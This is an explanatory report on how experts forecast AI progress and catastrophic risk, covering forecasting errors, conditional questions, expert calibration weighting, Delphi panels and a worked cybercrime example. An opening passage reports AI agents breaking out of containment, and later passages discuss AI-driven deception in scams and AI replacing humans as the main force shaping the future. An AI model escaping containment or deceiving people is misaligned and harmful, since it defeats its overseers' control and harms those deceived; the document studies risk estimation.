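People whose status depends on a skill may not want to believe that a machine will soon have it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes something like this in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He recalls that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that events such as AI agents breaking out of containment or AI solving a Millennium problem should cause alarm. Now that both have happened, he complains that some people insist nobody ever doubted they would, and name a new feat that would change their minds.

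Aaronson convincingly describes how some people change their standard after losing an argument, but he names none of them. Changing the standard afterwards is different from making a slow forecast, and it doesn't show that they were protecting their careers.

Most of the evidence suggests that professional interest was not an important cause. If it had been, specialists would be more sceptical about AI in their own field than outsiders who know as much about AI. Economists on the expert panel did not systematically expect smaller effects than computer scientists did, and the programmers thought AI was speeding up their own work when it was slowing them down. Litt publicly bet on his view and conceded before he had to. Superforecasters predicted that AI would pass them on ForecastBench sooner than any other group did, although Good Judgment disputed that this made them "bullish".

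*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions a historical tendency to place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years in the future. This tendency is compatible with concern for reputation, because a date that far away sounds serious but is unlikely to embarrass the forecaster soon. People may also just give such dates when they have no idea. Of the proposed causes, professional interest has the least evidence behind it.

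### Why superforecasters were often slower

Professional interest and attachment to a field's theory cannot fully explain the slow forecasts. Superforecasters have no loyalty to mathematics or virology and no theory to defend, but in the 2022 tournament they underestimated AI more than the AI specialists did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while the specialists gave 9%.

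Part of the reason is probably that superforecasters knew less about AI. Their habits may also have mattered. Most became superforecasters by answering questions about world politics, where dramatic change within a year or two is usually unlikely. People who have learned from such questions to distrust dramatic change will do badly on the few subjects where it is happening.

Good statistical training can have the same effect. Tversky and Kahneman tell of flight instructors who noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for an excellent landing and better after criticism for a bad one. The instructors concluded that praise was harmful. In fact, an excellent landing is partly luck, so the next one will probably be more ordinary whatever the instructor says. Forecasters learn to expect this kind of return to normal. If they give weight *w* to the old rate of progress *g*₀ and the rest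 to a new, faster rate *g*₁, they will predict

*g* = *w* *g*₀ + (1 − *w*) *g*₁

This is sensible when a fast year may have been a fluke, but it gives too low an answer when the pace has permanently changed, and at first nobody can be sure which has happened. Todd's early forecasts, halfway between the two trends, correspond to a *w* of about one half. In Steinhardt's contest, the forecasters expected about half of the actual rise in MMLU scores, which also looks like a compromise between no change and the actual pace. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has tested whether superforecasters reasoned this way.

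The same caution helped them in the virology trial, where their forecast for beginners with AI was too high but much closer to the result than the virologists'. By spring 2026 they no longer expected slower progress than the AI experts did, so their earlier error was not a permanent trait.

### Where forecasts lagged and where they did not

Protein structure, weather and mathematics all had plenty of suitable data, an easy way to check answers, or, in the case of weather, both. Specialists in these fields expected slower progress than occurred. In brain decoding, where recordings made outside the skull are noisy and scarce, caution has mostly proved justified so far. Wrong forecasts are also easier to identify in some fields than in others. Fields with public tests produce forecasts that can be proved wrong, but geneticists and neuroscientists made few that anyone could score. They might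 have been just as wrong about some of the models' abilities without leaving a record of it.

Forecast errors can differ as much within a field as between fields. Radiologists who built a test of hard cases were surprised by how quickly AI scores rose, although radiologists' jobs were safe. Biologists underestimated how quickly AI would improve on the written virology test, but they expected it to affect laboratory work too soon. In both fields, the direction of the error depended on whether the forecast was about the AI system alone or about what people would do with it.

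Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar division in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Most of the technical predictions held up, but most of those about politics and culture did not. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves while they reason, followed by AI agents, and he predicted roughly how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. Nardo attributes the technical successes largely to Kokotajlo's willingness to extend steady exponential trends, which are rare in politics, even when they led to conclusions that sounded like science fiction.

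However, forecasts of practical effects are sometimes too slow. Even the AI enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. Weather centres put learned models into daily use within about three years. They could run a new model alongside the old one, compare both with the next day's weather, and switch without the public having to do anything differently. By contrast, a hospital needs new rules on payment and liability before it can let software read scans on its own.

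## How to ask experts about AI risk

When experts misjudge how fast AI will improve, part of the mistake carries over into their estimates of how dangerous it will be. A survey from May and June 2026 gives a rough idea of how large that part is. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as an AI-related event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panelists gave one answer for slow progress until 2030, where AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and another for rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

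According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. If these were the only two possibilities, and rapid progress had a probability *r*, the overall risk would be

*R* = *r* × 10% + (1 − *r*) × 2%

A 23% chance of rapid progress gives a risk of 3.8%, and a 60% chance gives 6.8%. The table shows the same calculation for earlier dates.

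| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Overall, if *r* = 23% | Overall, if *r* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.29% | 0.63% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

The two weights are only illustrations. The lower one is the share of the panel that experts expected to report rapid progress in 2030, which is not a probability, and the calculation leaves out moderate progress. Medians also don't strictly combine this way, because the expert with the median answer for one scenario may be far from the median for the other. A proper calculation would find *R* for each expert and then take the median.

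Even so, the table shows roughly how much an error about speed matters. An expert who says 23% when 60% would be right gives a risk by 2100 that is too low by a factor of about 1.8. With these figures, an error about speed could change the answer by at most a factor of five.

Disagreements about consequences can be far larger. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Institute, in which eight experts with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was over 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was under 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed AI progress would triple in speed, but the gap remained.

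### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

Experts have often underestimated AI's progress, but the results of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament are a good reason not to simply raise all their risk estimates. Its AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and its superforecasters put it at about 2%. The specialists' forecasts of AI progress have since proved less wrong, but this seems to be weak support for their 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the questions settled so far with their views on several long-run risks, and every correlation was close to zero.

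This means that nobody can yet use a forecaster's record to decide whose estimate of catastrophe to believe. Accuracy and good judgement about risk may still be related, since the settled questions were few and not all about AI, and the groups differed little in accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

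A blanket correction could also count the same error twice. The panel's 10% already assumes rapid progress, so a history of underestimating speed is a reason to correct only *r*. Experts can also overestimate consequences, as virologists did when they greatly overestimated how many beginners with AI would succeed in the laboratory.

Smaller disasters may provide an earlier test of forecasts. The same 2026 survey asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if it happens by 2050, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about a disaster of this size, although in 2022 they had been much less worried about a catastrophe. Accuracy about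 smaller disasters may therefore be weak evidence of accuracy about catastrophes.

### Splitting the question

To estimate *R* directly, an expert has to know both how fast AI will improve and what it will do to hospitals, laboratories or banks, and hardly anyone does. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said a main weakness of expert estimates is the lack of people with expertise in both AI development and a field at risk. They also cited the general shortage of experts and the cost of consulting them.

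Organisers can get around this by using AI researchers and trend models to estimate when AI will reach a given ability, and asking field specialists what would follow if it did. Virologists then don't have to guess how quickly language models will improve, which they and other biologists have done badly. Trend models are needed because AI researchers have also often forecast slower progress than occurred, and because even the median forecast of participants in the 2022 tournament did not beat a simple continuation of the trend.

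*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more detailed version. Its developers break a risk scenario into parameters and choose an indicator of AI capability, such as a benchmark, for each one. For a cyberattack, the yearly harm might be

*H* = *N* × *A* × *P* × *D*

where *N* is the number of attackers, *A* the attacks each one makes in a year, *P* the chance that an attack succeeds, and *D* the damage it does. Experts estimate each parameter at several levels of AI capability. The developers would have preferred a formula that leads straight from test scores to harm, but they judged the connection too complex for one. The nuclear power industry relies on expert judgement for similar reasons.

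The drawback of splitting is that the errors multiply. If each of the four parameters could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, their product could easily be wrong by a factor of four. If the experts share an outlook and err in the same direction on all four, the factor is 16. Field specialists can also be poor judges of consequences, as the virologists were. But splitting shows which estimate was wrong, so somebody can run a trial to improve it.

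### Forecasts that depend on a test

A conditional forecast is more useful if people can observe the condition. METR's pilot survey asked experts and superforecasters for the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects, the experts hardly moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters went up to 18%. Observing that one result would therefore have removed most of the disagreement.

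The other test in the survey was RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks that take people about a day. Beating humans on it would have told either group little, because many respondents already expected that to happen by 2027. Probability theory explains why. If *H* is the event of interest and *T* is a pass on the test, then

P(*H*) = P(*T*) P(*H* | *T*) + (1 − P(*T*)) P(*H* | not *T*)

and so P(*H* | *T*) can be at most P(*H*) / P(*T*). A forecaster who gives acceleration an 8% chance and is 90% sure that AI will pass the test cannot go above 8.9% when it does. If the chance of a pass is only 20%, the same forecaster could go as high as 40%. A test on which the forecasters expect AI to fail can therefore teach them much more by surprising them.

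METR calls its results only suggestive because it had so few respondents, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Some participants also seem to have understood the definition of acceleration differently.

The chosen test must also measure what matters in practice. Biology and biosecurity specialists thought that a high AI score on a written virology test would make a large epidemic five times as likely, but after AI had reached that score, the trial with beginners found no clear benefit in the laboratory. Organisers could have avoided this mismatch by asking for forecasts conditional on the trial's result instead. Where a trial is too slow or expensive, they can at least check the test against real work periodically. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. It recommends that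 governments agree in advance on concrete signs that would prompt them to review their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks.

Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as statements about cause and effect. Alexander gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. Its victory would predict a bad economy the next year without having caused it. Similarly, the panel's estimates of 10% and 2% don't mean that slowing AI down would remove eight percentage points of risk. Rapid progress may also coincide with weaker regulation or fiercer competition, and panelists may have had those in mind.

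### Weighting experts by their calibration

If some experts judge uncertainty better than others, it seems sensible to give their answers more weight. The best-known way of doing this is Roger Cooke's classical model, which *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains in detail. Besides the questions of interest, experts answer calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which they judge the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

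For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above the high value. Let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be these expected shares, *s*₁ to *s*₄ the shares that actually occur, and *M* the number of calibration questions. The mismatch is

*L* = 2*M* Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

and the calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. With many questions, *L* follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, from which the score can be calculated. The table does this for three imaginary experts who each answered ten questions about AI progress.

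| True answers below the low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.0006 |

The top row is the best result possible with ten questions. In the bottom row, AI exceeded the expert's high value five times, and the expert would lose nearly all influence. A second score rewards narrow ranges, so nobody can do well just by giving very wide ones. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and organisers can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen limit.

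Most experts score poorly on statistical accuracy. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 scored below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later applications were statistically accurate.

The statistician Robert Clemen argued that weighted averages of expert forecasts do no better than equally weighted ones on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Cooke (2008) replied that analysts routinely check their results by removing calibration questions one at a time and recalculating. Later evidence partly supports both. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* set the weights with some of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted forecasts were less well calibrated on the test questions than equally weighted ones,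 but they were twice as informative when at least half the questions were used to set the weights. Whether calibration or informativeness matters more depends on what a decision-maker needs. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who criticised such weighting in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued in a follow-up that only experiments could settle its value.

Applying the method to AI raises further difficulties. Weighting can favour the experts who were least surprised, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share, because a weighted average of their probabilities always lies between the lowest and the highest. The method is also designed for quantities, such as costs or success rates, and analysts have rarely used it for yes-or-no events. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 calibration questions in the same format as the real ones, because skill at one kind of estimate may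 not carry over to another. No one can write 15 such questions about past AI catastrophes. Organisers could use the method to estimate how quickly AI will improve or how often an attack will succeed, but they would need another way to judge the final step to catastrophe.

### Discussion in rounds

In a Delphi study, experts answer privately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity should stop a famous professor from swaying the others by reputation. The risk-modelling study uses a variant called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best guess, and finally how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. Asking for the extremes first is meant to reduce overconfidence.

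*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. Over three rounds, they estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would cause within five years, first if current practice continued and then if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. Asking for both estimates shows how much harm the experts think the precautions would prevent. The five risks they rated most severe included dangerous AI capabilities and a separate category for weapons and cyberattacks. These categories overlap, so adding up the 24 estimates would count some harm twice.

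Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk, which ensured that they knew the subject. But people who choose to work on AI risk may be more worried about it than equally informed people who don't, and more rounds of discussion would not remove that difference.

*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, McBride and colleagues, describes general agreement that structured groups reduce individual biases, but continuing disagreement about whether to give some members' judgements more weight than others'. Discussion can make a forecast worse, and may have done so with the AI specialists' forecasts of training costs in the 2022 tournament.

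In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

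The exercise mostly failed to persuade the participants, but it did locate their disagreement. Both groups gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming people in nearly all economically relevant areas of thought by 2100, but they differed over what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Better forecasts of capability would therefore have done little to bring them together. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, and one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

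### Years, probabilities and odds

The wording of a question can change an estimate as much as new evidence does. Surveys can ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that it will happen by a given year. Logically the answers should agree, but AI researchers tend to give later forecasts when asked for the chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the effect of framing at 10 to 15 years for the same definition of advanced AI. Neither form is known to be more accurate. Organisers can give each form to half of the experts and publish both results, so that readers see how much the wording affects the answers.

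Asking experts for a year can hide the assumption that the event will happen. In spring 2026 the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that can outperform excellent professionals at almost all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median date of 2050, but that date applies only if they agree before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is nearer 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

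For very unlikely events, wording can matter even more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those shown the odds of some rare events as examples gave lower estimates, by a factor of nearly a million. Experts may be steadier than graduates, but a figure such as 0.08% still needs checking with another wording. It also helps to ask about the risk from all causes. In the rapid scenario, the panel's median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. Anyone who gave a higher estimate for AI alone than for all causes must have made a mistake.

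### Current models and repeated panels

Before asking experts about the future, organisers can show them what AI does now. The strongest argument for this is that respondents to the virology survey misjudged what existing models could do. Ideally, the experts would try the latest systems on tasks from their own work. A demonstration chosen by a company could leave them too impressed, as the early success of image recognition may have done with Hinton. No experiment seems to have tested whether such a session improves forecasts, and people who follow AI closely have also underestimated how fast it would progress.

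Asking the same people the same questions again shows whether they are learning. Nine months after its first survey, the panel again rated how important AI would be by 2040. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" most likely had risen from 38% to 53%. The most common answer among superforecasters had risen from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

Repetition can also reveal a bias before any event settles the matter. A forecaster who uses information well should not be able to predict the direction of their own next change of mind. If *p*₁ is today's probability and *p*₂ is next year's, then on average

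E[*p*₂] = *p*₁

because a forecaster who expected to be more confident next year should be more confident already. If a panel's dates move earlier in survey after survey, the next set will probably be too late as well. Two surveys are not enough to establish this, since one piece of unexpected news can move everybody at once. Frequent surveys help here and also keep the answers current.

### AI forecasters as an extra voice

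AI systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions, at least on the available tests, and are much cheaper to consult. An organiser can ask a system the same question in 20 wordings to see how much the answer varies, which would exhaust a human expert. Some researchers also use language models as Delphi panel members. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests this for risk estimates, and cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios agreed only moderately with people's and had a positive bias.

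AI systems are known to be weak at conditional questions, which matter most for policy. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he consulted in November 2026 thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters at this. The Institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times to see what the change causes, which they can't do with real elections or laws.

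AI forecasters also seem to underestimate AI. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and AI solved one in September. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop worried about how little evidence there is on how well simulated experts answer highly technical questions, though they wanted to find out. For now, it is safer to report an AI forecast separately than to count it among the experts' forecasts. If the errors of 100 simulated experts have a correlation of 0.9, together they provide little more information than one.

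### A question redesigned

Suppose a finance ministry asks experts how likely AI is to cause a disastrous rise in cybercrime. The experts could disagree about what counts as disastrous, which AI the ministry means, and what deadline it has in mind. A better question starts with an outcome that somebody already measures. The FBI reported $10.3 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, so the ministry could ask for the chance that the FBI's figure for 2031 will exceed $100 billion.

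Next, the organisers work out the trend. Losses roughly doubled in three years, and two more doublings would bring them to about $87 billion in 2031. The Institute's panel expected slower growth even with rapid AI progress, with a median forecast of $70 billion in that scenario and $46 billion after slow progress. There may be good reasons for that, and two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but the experts should see the $87 billion projection and explain why their forecasts differ from it.

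Many panelists thought that AI-enabled deception would drive future losses, so the condition should test deception on real people. An independent evaluator recruits volunteers who agree to receive simulated scams sometime in the following months. The condition is met if, by the end of 2028, an AI agent working alone gets at least as many volunteers to send play money as a team of professional security testers does. The rules must cover awkward cases in advance. For example, the panel had also forecast when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the models had already been released.

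AI researchers try the latest systems and then estimate the chance that an AI system will pass the test. Half of them give a year and half give a probability. A trend model provides another estimate. In this invented example, the estimates range from 40% to 70%. Fraud investigators and bank security staff are not asked this question. They first answer 15 calibration questions about figures due in the next FBI report, and then estimate the losses for 2031 with and without a pass. Their answers are weighted after a round of anonymous discussion.

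| | Low value (5%) | Middle value (50%) | High value (95%) | Chance of exceeding $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes | $40 billion | $85 billion | $160 billion | 41% |
| AI does not pass | $30 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion | 14% |

The last column follows from the others if, as in Cooke's model, the probability is spread evenly between neighbouring values. After a pass, for example, $100 billion lies a fifth of the way from the middle value to the high one, so the chance of exceeding it is 0.8 × 45% + 5%, or 41%. The overall chance is then

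0.4 × 41% + 0.6 × 14% ≈ 25%

if a pass has a 40% chance, and about 33% if it has a 70% chance.

The ministry can now ask how a policy would change the estimates. For example, it might consider requiring banks to hold any first payment to a new recipient for a day. The specialists answer again, assuming that the rule is in force for reasons unrelated to the level of fraud, so that their answers reflect the rule's effect. If their estimates fall from 41% to 25% and from 14% to 10%, the overall chance falls to between 16% and 21%. The rule would then make a bigger difference than the whole disagreement about the speed of AI, and the ministry could act without settling that disagreement.

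The organisers repeat the survey every six months and list an AI forecaster's answers separately. They can score the specialists' shorter-term forecasts against each new FBI report, and by the end of 2028 the scam trial will have answered the researchers' question. In 2032 they can score one row of the table against the losses for 2031, but they can never score the other row because it describes a scenario that will not have happened.
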